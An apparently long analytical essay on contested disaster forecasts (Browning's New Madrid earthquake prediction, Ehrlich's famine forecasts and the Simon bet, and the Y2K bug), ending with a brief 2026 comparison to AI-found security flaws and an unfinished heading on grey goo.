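In Missouri alone, homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day there before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Schools closed in parts of five states, keeping up to 40,000 pupils at home in Missouri. Many districts closed because they expected high absenteeism, which would have cut their state funding. State emergency agencies spent $200,000 responding to the prediction, and Spence and colleagues put the total economic impact at many tens of millions of dollars. Not all of this was wasted, since the insurance covered a real risk, although people had bought it in a panic over a mistaken prediction.

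More than 30 television and radio trucks came to New Madrid, where a restaurant sold "quakeburgers" and a bar held a "Shake, Rattle and Roll" party. The predicted earthquake did not happen, and by midday on 4 December nearly all the reporters had left.

Strictly speaking, a quiet day at New Madrid was weak evidence against Browning, who had given it a 50 per cent chance himself. It only halves the odds that he was right. But he had also named Tokyo and the Hayward fault. Stewart's memo gives the chance of at least one earthquake among the three places as 87 per cent, treating each as an independent coin toss:

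1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

All three stayed quiet, which by Browning's own estimate had only a 1 in 8 chance. Stewart also reported that Browning was virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north, but the USGS catalogue lists no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more anywhere in the world between 25 November and 10 December, a period in which about five would be normal.

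Browning's prediction allowed two tests that an undated warning of disaster does not. Anyone could check the claim within days of the deadline, and the panel could check his method beforehand because the method had already produced other dates.

### The real hazard

Browning's prediction was unfounded, but the New Madrid seismic zone is dangerous. The earthquakes of 1811–12 destroyed the town of New Madrid and toppled chimneys 250 miles away in Louisville. Spence and colleagues put their magnitudes at 8.1 to 8.3, though more recent estimates are closer to 7.5. The zone had two more earthquakes above magnitude 6, in 1843 and 1895.

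The panel cited a 40 to 63 per cent chance of another earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of a repeat of 1811–12. It noted that a newer model made the first figure two to three times lower and the second about twice as high. Seismologists agreed that the hazard existed but disagreed about its size. In 1990 the USGS published *Tecumseh's prophecy*, a plan for studying the zone more intensively.

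This made the prediction awkward to rebut, because seismologists had to say both that Browning was wrong and that a damaging earthquake could come at any time. Many people took the second statement to mean that he might be right. Arkansas's education department made both points clearly in a memo to schools, quoted by Education Week (1990). It said that there was no reason to expect the tides to trigger an earthquake on 3 December, but that this was "no reason to be complacent".

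The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared, and he probably did, at least for a while. But Memphis State sent out 10,000 preparedness kits while telling people that his date was baseless, so officials could use the attention the prediction brought without lending it credibility. Stewart himself had warned in his memo that people might become cynical and stop preparing if the day passed quietly.

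Browning said he had predicted a major earthquake, which seismologists still cannot do. According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, no scientist has ever predicted one, and the agency can calculate only the probability that one will occur in a given area over a number of years.

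## The famines forecast in The Population Bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, made a prediction that took more than ten years to test, whereas anyone could check Browning's within a week. In May 1968 Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, a paperback he wrote with his wife Anne. It opens, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions extended the period to the 1980s.

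Few people noticed the book at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. By 1971 it had sold more than two million copies. The Conversation reports that Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on the popular American television programme *The Tonight Show* and became the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth.

### How much of an outsider Ehrlich was

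Ehrlich had trained as an entomologist. As a young researcher he studied how butterflies spread across a landscape and how small populations survive (Mongabay, 2026). He therefore knew a lot about how animal populations grow and shrink, but agronomists and economists were better placed to judge how much wheat India could grow, and demographers to judge how many children Indians would have. Stanford made him a professor of population studies only in 1977, nine years after the book came out (Dorling, 2026, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*).

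Some specialists were just as alarmed. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that poor countries had exploding populations and static farm output, and could not pay for all the food they would need to import. A severe drought in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967 made this seem plausible, and India got through it with large shipments of American wheat. Ehrlich's main contribution was to bring this fear to a much larger audience.

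### Population against food

The argument compared two rates of growth. In 1968 the world's population was growing by about 2.1 per cent a year, the fastest rate ever recorded. To find how long a population takes to double at that rate, divide 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the rate:

0.693 ÷ 0.021 = 33 years

Ehrlich thought that farmers could not raise output as quickly as the population was growing. If food production had grown by only 1 per cent a year, food per person would have fallen by about 10 per cent in a decade, and many people who already had barely enough would have starved. According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, Ehrlich extended current trends and assumed that people would not change their behaviour.

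That method had already produced a stranger forecast. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that the population had grown faster as it got larger, and they fitted a curve to the historical figures:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The number in brackets reaches zero late in 2026, which makes the population infinite. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date as Friday 13 November, which was also his birthday, so they may not have been entirely serious. DeGeurin (2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The curve was still fairly close in 2000, when it gave 6.9 billion people and there were about 6.1 billion, but for 2020 it gave about 27 billion when there were 7.8 billion.

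Extending the 1968 growth rate predicted population well over the next decade. Growth of 2.1 per cent a year would have produced about 4.4 billion people by 1978, and there were about 4.3 billion. Ehrlich was therefore wrong mainly about food, and falling birth rates can't be the main reason the famines he forecast for the 1970s didn't happen.

### Famine deaths after 1968

The table shows total famine deaths by the decade in which each famine began. The figures are from the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) and include only famines that killed at least 100,000 people.

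| Decade | Deaths | Deadliest famine |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.5 million | German-occupied Soviet territory, 4.1 million |
| 1950s | 36.1 million | China, 36 million |
| 1960s | 1.4 million | Biafra (Nigeria), 1.3 million |
| 1970s | 3.2 million | Bangladesh, 1.5 million |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia, 800,000 |
| 1990s | 1.1 million | North Korea, 330,000 |

Famine deaths in the 1970s and 1980s total about 4.8 million. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so even counting the 1980s, Ehrlich's figure was more than 40 times too high. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) includes smaller famines and uses different estimates, which add up to about 4.5 million for the same two decades, or 5.8 million using the highest figure for each famine.

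These counts are uncertain. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa. But researchers could not have overlooked a disaster of the size that Ehrlich forecast. If 200 million people had starved in ten years, that would have been 20 million a year in a world of about four billion:

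20 million ÷ 4 billion = 5 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year

The world's death rate was then about 13 per 1,000, so the forecast famines would have raised it by more than a third. Instead it fell to 10 per 1,000 by the late 1980s, according to the encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb*. The article also reports that calories per person have risen by 24 per cent while the population has more than doubled.

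The famines that did occur mostly had other causes. Our World in Data reports no significant fall in food production or food per person in Bangladesh in 1974. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. The Khmer Rouge starved Cambodia through forced collective farming, and a wartime blockade starved Biafra. Population growth may have left some of these places more vulnerable, but a worldwide shortage of food did not cause the deaths.

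Because hunger was a real problem and a population can outgrow its food supply, the alarm was overblown rather than unfounded.

### Why the food supply kept up

Traditional wheat is tall, and if farmers give it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy heads of grain make it fall over. In Mexico the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short, stiff-stemmed varieties that stayed upright even when heavily fertilised. India imported 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Breeders in the Philippines produced similar rice. Ehrlich had written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with India who thought it would feed itself by 1971, if ever.

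Birth rates also fell, which made more difference after the 1970s. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports a drop from 6 births per mother in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008, though these figures fit poorer countries better than the world as a whole. Ehrlich attributed the fall to contraception, new jobs for women, the rising cost of a large family, and education, especially of women. The world's population growth rate has roughly halved since his book appeared.

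Some ecologists think Ehrlich's training misled him. Knowledge Problem's *No Population Bomb* quotes Erle Ellis, an ecologist who once believed that humans, like bacteria in a dish, were nearing the limits of their environment. He later rejected this view because the conditions that sustain people "are not natural". Unlike a caterpillar, which can only eat the plants it finds, a farmer facing a shortage can plant something better. Scarcity also raises prices, which rewards anyone who grows more or wastes less, and it gives governments a reason to act. During a drought in Maharashtra, India, in the early 1970s, public works employed up to five million people so that they could afford food. Researchers still disagree about whether any significant number died.

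People's ability to adapt is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume behaviour won't change, but they won't always adapt in time. Borlaug had begun his work in Mexico in the 1940s, and without that head start the new wheat would have come too late for the 1970s. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he described the improvement in food supply as a breathing space and warned that population growth could still undo it.

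Ehrlich's supporters would be partly right to say that warnings such as his helped to prevent the famines, because the wider fear of hunger was one reason American foundations and governments paid for plant breeding and family planning. But *The Population Bomb* came too late to explain the new crops, which Indian farmers were already planting. Ehrlich had also said that no crash programme would work, so if one did, his forecast was still wrong. And he praised the Paddocks' plan to withhold food aid from countries they considered beyond saving, including India. If the United States had followed that advice during the next bad harvest, it might have caused some of the deaths he was predicting. Dorling argues, more plausibly, that the book made contraception and abortion more widely available, but this can have had little effect on the food supply by 1980.

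### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity made the Earth's resources effectively unlimited, and he offered to bet on it. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

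The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper. The metals had lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Blackman's *Wanna bet on that hypothesis?* gives the figure as $567.07, apparently by swapping two digits.

Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity. Emmett and Grabowski point out in *Better lucky than good* that he had in effect sold Ehrlich's metals short, so he gained if their prices fell and lost if they rose. The result of such a trade depends heavily on when it starts and ends. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) therefore asked in *Luck or Skill?* who would have won with the same metals in other periods. In the published version, Kiel and colleagues (2010) examined all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent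 of them, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. Over 25 years he would have won 59.5 per cent of the time.

These figures make Ehrlich's position look stronger than it was. The periods overlap, so a single boom affects many of them, and the data end after several years of steeply rising prices. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data later extended the comparison to 2022. The winner again changed from decade to decade, but according to the economics website Econlib, her main conclusion was that the five metals cost about as much as they had in 1900. The world's population had grown almost fivefold by then. Simon was lucky in his decade, but the long record does not support the idea that population growth must make metals scarcer, and metal prices have very little to do with whether people starve.

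In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, this time on environmental and social trends such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself, such as life expectancy. By then the two sides were making different claims that could both have been right. Over the first ten years, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on most of the trends that can be measured well.

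### Sterilisation in India

The alarm did its worst damage through policies meant to prevent the disaster. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) reports that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Ehrlich had argued in 1968 that the United States should press India to sterilise fathers of three or more children, and should supply helicopters and surgical instruments for the work. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

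Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says *The Population Bomb* "triggered a wave of repression around the world". This is probably too strong for India, which might well have turned to coercion without the book. The government had run a family planning programme since 1952, and an Indian minister had already proposed the compulsory sterilisation that Ehrlich endorsed. President Lyndon Johnson had used food aid to press India on birth control before the book appeared. Coercion on this scale also became much easier after Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency and suspended civil liberties in 1975.

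Dorling says the Ehrlichs' work also encouraged China's one-child policy. That connection is less direct, because the calculations that persuaded Chinese leaders came largely from Song Jian, a missile scientist who had drawn on European models of limits to growth.

Ehrlich is more clearly responsible for what he recommended. He told millions of readers that hundreds of millions of people were certain to die, and a forecast that dire can make almost any measure seem justified. India carried out the sterilisations years before the forecast period ended, so nobody could yet cite its failure as a reason to stop. Dorling writes that Ehrlich never expressed regret about the policies.

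### Ehrlich's defence and recent assessments

In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That matches the number he had forecast, but over four decades instead of one or two. Most of these people died from long-term undernourishment and related diseases, and such deaths were already common when he wrote. He had predicted that the death rate would rise, but it fell. Also in 2009, he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book had been "much too optimistic" because they had not foreseen dangers such as the speed of climate change. In a later interview, Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he conceded only that he would give some things a "different emphasis". The unforeseen dangers should be judged on their own evidence, and they do not make the famine forecast more accurate.

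Famine has become more common again. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killed fewer than nine million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the previous hundred years. But it also finds that recent famines killed as many people in five years as those of 1990 to 2000. Most of the recent deaths happened in wars, in places such as Yemen, Sudan and the Tigray region of Ethiopia.

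Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and people still disagreed sharply about him. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, portrays him as a scientist who believed he had a duty to speak out. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* complains that journalists never stopped treating him as an authority, and that *60 Minutes* interviewed him as an expert on extinction as late as 2023. Many sceptics now use him as the standard example of a false prophet, including in arguments about AI.

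Dorling praises Ehrlich's work on evolution but thinks he paid too much attention to population and too little to consumption. In 1971 Ehrlich and John Holdren proposed the formula I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact is population times affluence (consumption per person) times a factor for technology. Dorling points out that affluence is total consumption divided by population, so population cancels out, leaving only total consumption and technology. The algebra is correct, but population still matters because more people will consume more in total unless each of them consumes less.

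On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas objects that it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and left out his support for forced sterilisation. The claim in her headline that he was wrong about everything does not account for his research on butterflies and plants. But she is right that a scientific journal should have told readers plainly that the famines he forecast did not happen.

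## The Y2K bug: overblown, or averted by repair work?

Most people who warned about the Y2K bug said that computers would fail unless somebody repaired them, whereas Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines he forecast. By the end of 1999 companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming.

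### A subtraction that goes wrong

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains the fault using the age of someone born in 1950. A program that stores only the last two digits of each year subtracts 50 from the current year:

In 1999: 99 − 50 = 49

In 2000: 00 − 50 = −50

The second answer should be 50, not −50. A program that got −50 might keep working normally, because not every task depends on dates. It might also accept the number and fill a database with errors, or stop working. It was very hard to predict which would happen in a given system, so somebody had to check it.

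The same mistake could produce absurd bills. At one video shop, according to Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, the computer took a tape to have been out since 1900 and charged a late fee of $91,250. That is a century at $2.50 a day:

100 × 365 × $2.50 = $91,250

Programmers had dropped the first two digits of years to save memory, which cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. They continued to do so after the need to save memory had passed. IBM kept two-digit years in its very successful System/360 computers in 1964 and acknowledged the problem only in 1995, according to *Y2K* (Taylor, 1999).

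The best repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where a system had no room for them, programmers could add a rule for interpreting two digits instead. The Conversation gives the example of reading 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. In 2000, a system using that rule would correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 40. But it would read a birth year of 1950 as 2050 and still calculate an age of −50. Programmers had to choose a dividing year to suit each system, and two systems with different dividing years could read the same two digits as different years.

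### Who warned of what

The warnings combined claims that software would fail, that the economy would suffer, and that society might collapse. The insiders were different people for each claim.

Bemer and de Jager were software insiders. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, de Jager had spent almost fifteen years in the computer industry, rising from programmer to systems manager. In 1977, as a new operator at IBM, he told his manager that a banking computer would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed.

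Anyone could test this claim early by setting a computer's clock forward. Staff at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, did so in 1993, and Taylor reports that the alert system crashed. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a consultancy tested 4,000 popular PC programs and found that 64.2 per cent could go wrong in some way. Some of those programs made only occasional mistakes, so the figure is better evidence of how common the fault was than of how much harm it would do.

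The best-known forecaster of economic damage was Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist who in 1998 put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 per cent. Communications of the ACM objected that he had no apparent background in writing or maintaining software. This is true, but few programmers knew much about recessions. The question was hybridized, in Ballantyne's sense, because the answer depended on both how many programs would fail and how well businesses would cope.

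Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, who led the US Senate's work on the bug, was less sure. In a June 1998 statement quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, he said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, in February 1999, that the economy could suffer badly if people lost faith in their banks or investments, even without major computer failures.

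Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, became the best-known person predicting collapse. Writers like him thought the bug might destroy modern society and make room for a simpler one. North had no standing in computing, though LA Weekly recommended his website for its huge collection of links and noted that many others also predicted doom.

Some people much closer to the problem made similar claims. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world going "on strike" at once, with no air traffic, traffic lights or deliveries. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, recalled in January 2000 that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as people knew it would end if nobody did any more work. That prediction assumed no further repairs, so the quiet rollover could not refute it.

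Nobody was really an insider on collapse, because engineers understood their own power station or telephone exchange, but no established field studied how computer failures might spread from one industry to another. The public was worried but mostly did not expect the worst. In a poll that Taylor reported in January 1999, 59 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, 33 per cent thought they might stockpile food and water, and 9 per cent thought it likely that the world as they knew it would end.

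Communications of the ACM suggests why some software experts also expected disaster. Clients call in a famous consultant only when a project is in serious trouble. After a few years, the consultant may conclude that most programmers are incompetent and could not finish the repairs in time. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about other people's motives.

### The bill

There was no agreed method for adding up the cost. The table gives estimates from three sources: *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem; *The Y2K scare* (2005), by Quiggin; and an article by Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, a British body that promoted the repairs (Guenier, in *Y2K aftermath*).

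| Place | Who made or reported the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | About $100 billion |
| United States | International Data Corporation | $134 billion |
| United States | Gartner Group | $150–225 billion |
| Britain | Guenier | More than £20 billion |
| Australia | Australian government | A$12 billion |
| World | International Data Corporation | $320 billion |
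| World | A *Newsweek* journalist | $500 billion |

These totals probably overstate the extra cost of the bug. The Commerce Department noted that some of the money went on computers and software that organisations would have bought later anyway. Quiggin thought the Australian figure might be too high, because the national government had spent only A$544 million on its own programme.

The expense was a serious problem for some companies. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 American department stores, spent $10 million on new registers and other equipment. It later filed for bankruptcy protection and partly blamed unexpected Y2K costs.

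### What broke

Some failures came early. In the last days of December 1999, about 5 per cent of the card terminals that British banks supplied to shops malfunctioned because they checked dates four days ahead. Surveys before the rollover found that more than 70 per cent of American companies had already experienced Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed.

Four weeks after the rollover, Willemssen (2000) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the main American failures to Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. The Defense Department lost the use of a satellite intelligence system because ground computers could not process its data, and did not fully restore it until 3 January. At least $50 million in payments to hospitals and other health care providers arrived a day late. A system that warns of dangerous winds near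 runways failed at eight sites for up to two hours and twelve minutes. It had no backup, so the failure could have disrupted flights in severe weather.

The Senate committee's list of failures is thirteen pages long. It includes a heating failure in a South Korean apartment building, a court in Bari, Italy, that lost its 1999 data, and 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that the bug had caused each one.

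Repairs caused some of the trouble. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the bug produced faulty water and rubbish bills, and 20,000 customers received theirs a month late. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because its updated software had filled the government listings with errors.

There were probably many more failures than anyone recorded, because companies had no reason to advertise them. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report theirs. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. But no one could have hidden a blackout across a large country or the failure of a major bank.

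Errors that nobody noticed were more worrying. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. This was the same subtraction error as in Loeb's example, and it did serious harm because the results looked believable.

### The official reviews

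The Senate committee published its final report, "Crisis Averted", on 29 February 2000 and then disbanded. It concluded that the spending had been necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made the threat look too serious to justify doing less. That reasoning could be right even if the danger later proved small, because it depends on what people knew when they made the decision.

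Willemssen reported that 99 per cent of the government's most important systems were ready in October 1999, up from 19 per cent in August 1997. The GAO credited leadership and cooperation, concluding in September 2000 that strong partnerships between government and business had prevented computers from crashing, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000).

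Both bodies were judging a campaign that they had helped to lead. The committee had held 35 hearings to press people into action. The GAO had warned in its 1997 *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that every federal agency was at risk of widespread failures, and it went on to issue more than 160 reports and statements on the subject. Their accounts are good evidence of what people repaired and what still broke, but much weaker evidence that spending less would have failed, because neither body set out to compare the programme with a cheaper one.

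### Quiggin's case for waiting

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland and an outsider to software, thought the insiders and officials were exaggerating the Y2K threat. He published an article called "Y2K bug may never bite" in September 1999, before the outcome was known. In a 2005 paper, he argued that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems, but that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted.

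He proposed "fix on failure", which meant waiting until something went wrong and then repairing it, as people usually do with software faults. He made an exception for a few systems that a business could not run without and that had to work continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. He thought everything else could wait because organisations were used to unreliable computers and already had ways of coping with them. For example, date calculations had often gone wrong in leap years without anyone treating it as a crisis.

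Quiggin emphasized managers' fear of blame, and did not think consultants had invented the scare to make money. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money, but could be fired or expose the company to a lawsuit if a system failed. Repairing everything was safe, because if nothing went wrong at New Year, that would look like proof that the repairs had worked. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits were more common, spent so much.

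This explains well how people could have overspent, but managers can have selfish reasons for doing necessary work. The pattern across countries is also less consistent than he suggests. According to the Senate committee, some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

Guenier compared the repairs to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house never burns down. He thought organisations that did nothing about Y2K were simply lucky. He added that insurers, whose business is judging risk, had almost entirely refused to cover the bug. But he admitted that they would have made a lot of money by covering it, and that companies had perhaps spent too much.

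The comparison with insurance is fair as far as it goes, but how much insurance is worth buying depends on the price. The $100 billion that the United States spent was about 1 per cent of a year's national output. Suppose the bug would otherwise have caused a severe recession costing 5 per cent, or $500 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the repairs were worth buying if the chance of that recession was more than one in five:

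$100 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.2

Quiggin's alternative, however, was to repair the critical systems and leave the rest. Suppose that would have cost half as much and removed nine-tenths of the risk. The other $50 billion would then have bought only the last tenth:

$50 billion ÷ (0.1 × $500 billion) = 1

With these numbers, the second half of the spending would break even only if a severe recession had been certain without any repairs. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the repairs could have been a bargain overall even if half the money was badly spent.

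### What the comparisons can show

Nobody can observe what would have happened on 1 January 2000 without the repairs, so the best available evidence comes from places, firms and times in which people had done less repair work. Most of Quiggin's case depends on these comparisons.

Italy is his main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated later that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Italy had only scattered problems, and so did poorer countries that had done almost nothing to prepare.

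Defenders of the repairs answer that Italy had done more than it seemed. Guenier wrote that large Italian companies had not ignored the bug, though their government was less publicly active than the British and American governments. The Senate committee thought multinational companies had repaired their systems wherever they operated, and that many countries had done a great deal of work in the last two months of 1999. Late starters could use American tools and experience. Some had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others had extra staff ready to run things by hand.

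Software companies also distributed their fixes worldwide, as The Conversation points out, so people who had made no preparations still benefited.

Quiggin had answers to some of these objections. Even if poor countries had few computers that could fail, Italy had plenty. And if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each had to be checked, Italy could not have escaped it by borrowing American fixes. This argument is strong against the fears about devices but weaker against those about software, because a company can correct a program once and send the new version to every customer.

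He also asked why Australia should not have copied Italy, if borrowing other countries' work was so effective. Copying Italy might have been sensible for a small country, but not every country could have done it, because somebody had to produce the corrections first. Italy's experience is therefore good evidence that a country could manage without an American-style campaign while others were running one, but it doesn't help much in judging what would have happened if nobody had.

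Small firms and schools also often did little to prepare. Many had problems, but few had lasting trouble. The Senate committee's list includes malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France and failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain. The American government's Y2K council explained that firms tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Quiggin replied that fixing faults as they appeared was exactly the policy he had recommended.

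He seems to be right about small organisations, but their experience is much weaker evidence about large ones. As Guenier pointed out, a small firm can write its invoices by hand while someone repairs the computer. A bank with millions of accounts can't fall back on handwritten records, and it might have to find many faults at once in programs that nobody fully understands.

The quiet of 1999 is the third comparison. Many programs already had to handle dates in 2000 during that year, for instance because an organisation's financial year had begun. The Gartner Group had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur in 1999. Quiggin reasoned that the failures still to come should then be about twice as numerous:

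65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9

He knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000, double the 1999 figure, was also zero, even if nobody did any more repairs.

This argument could be made before the deadline, and its forecast was roughly correct. But it relies on Gartner's estimate, which was uncertain, and assumes that the failures of 1999 were typical of those to come. Gartner expected faults in devices to peak at the New Year, so a quiet 1999 was weaker evidence about them. Programmers had also been repairing systems for several years by then, so the lack of failures could not show that the earlier repairs had been unnecessary. It was a reason to spend less in the second half of 1999, but much of the money had been spent by that time.

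A better comparison comes from American shops, because it involves the same software with and without the repair. One company that made a card payment system had told its customers in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. According to Willemssen, more than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order businesses did not install it. By 6 January their systems had charged customers twice in over 470,000 transactions, an average of about 67 for each merchant:

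470,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 67

So the fault was real, the repair worked, and merchants who skipped it had trouble within days. But the damage was limited. Card companies refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and more than 5,800 had done so by 19 January. A week later, the two main card companies said they had corrected the vast majority of the charges. Supporters of repair and of fix on failure can both cite this example. It can't show what would have happened if the large banks and card networks had failed at the same time and been unable to correct others' mistakes.

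Tests with the clock set forward are the most direct evidence, because they compare a system with itself. Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the rollover, drew replies from people who had done this work. A software engineer wrote that he and his colleagues had found faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Samples there are perishable and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure could have been serious. Quiggin accepted that for large organisations with critical systems, the bug was "a big deal" and the repairs a success. He still objected to the effort elsewhere. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, where the official advice extended to checking the microwave ovens.

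Tests also produced the best evidence against the fear of collapse. Much of that fear concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, because people could often repair them only by replacing the whole device. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last three months of 1999 reduced the estimate to 0.001 per cent:

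2% ÷ 0.001% = 2,000

The forecast was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. It implied 20,000 to 30,000 failures per million chips, but the actual number was ten. Repairs can't explain this gap, because most of the chips were never at risk. Quiggin explains that a brief loss of power, such as a battery change, often resets a device's date, so a machine that needed the right date to work would already have been failing regularly.

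### A verdict on each claim

Bemer and de Jager were right that software would fail. Tests confirmed the date fault in many important systems, and it caused thousands of errors even after years of repair. De Jager's picture of every unrepaired program stopping at once was overblown, because many programs made only small mistakes or did not use dates in any way that mattered.

Yardeni's forecast of a recession was overblown. He was predicting what would happen after whatever repairs people managed to finish, and the world economy grew by more than 4 per cent in 2000. An American recession did begin in March 2001, but it followed a crash in technology shares. He gave a recession a 70 per cent chance, so one failure doesn't prove that his odds were unreasonable, but he clearly underestimated how much programmers could repair and how well businesses would cope.

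The repair work probably averted serious disruption in banking, health care and government payments, but it is much less certain that it averted a recession. With no repairs at all, double charges and lost records on a much larger scale could have cost a great deal. But companies would have begun repairing systems as soon as they failed, so the fair comparison is with a late and hurried repair effort.

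The fear that society would collapse was also overblown, and the repairs do much less to justify it. The most frightening version depended on huge numbers of embedded chips failing, and tests found that almost none would. The failures that did occur tended not to spread. Unrepaired power or telephone software could in theory have caused a chain of failures, but nobody has produced good evidence that this was likely. Koskinen's claim that the world as people knew it would have ended without further work was far too strong.

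The hardest thing to judge is whether the money was well spent. Communications of the ACM suspected that 99 per cent of it was, while Quiggin thought most of it was wasted, and neither had figures to show it. Both could be partly right, since the first was thinking of programmers correcting large systems and the second of offices checking their ovens.

A cheap experiment could have narrowed the disagreement. Organisations could have kept unrepaired copies of some programs and run them on spare machines in January 2000, with the real date and copies of real data. Auditors could then have counted the faults, estimated the harm each would have done, and compared it with the cost of the repair. This would have shown which repairs mattered, though not how failures might spread between organisations. Quiggin knew of no serious evaluation of any kind. Australia's official report on the A$12 billion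 effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

### Flaws found by AI

In 2026 some writers compared Y2K with the rush to fix security flaws that AI systems had begun to find in large numbers. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, wrote in April that organisations everywhere would again have to update their systems at once, but this time without knowing which systems were faulty or when the deadline was. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, reported that publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000 for the year by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also reported suspicions that hurried repairs had contributed to outages at several large organisations, which recalls the faulty bills in Manatee County. Fix on failure is a riskier policy for security flaws than it was for most Y2K faults, because an attacker can choose when to exploit a flaw and may conceal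 the attack.

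## Grey goo: the fear of self-copying nanomachines
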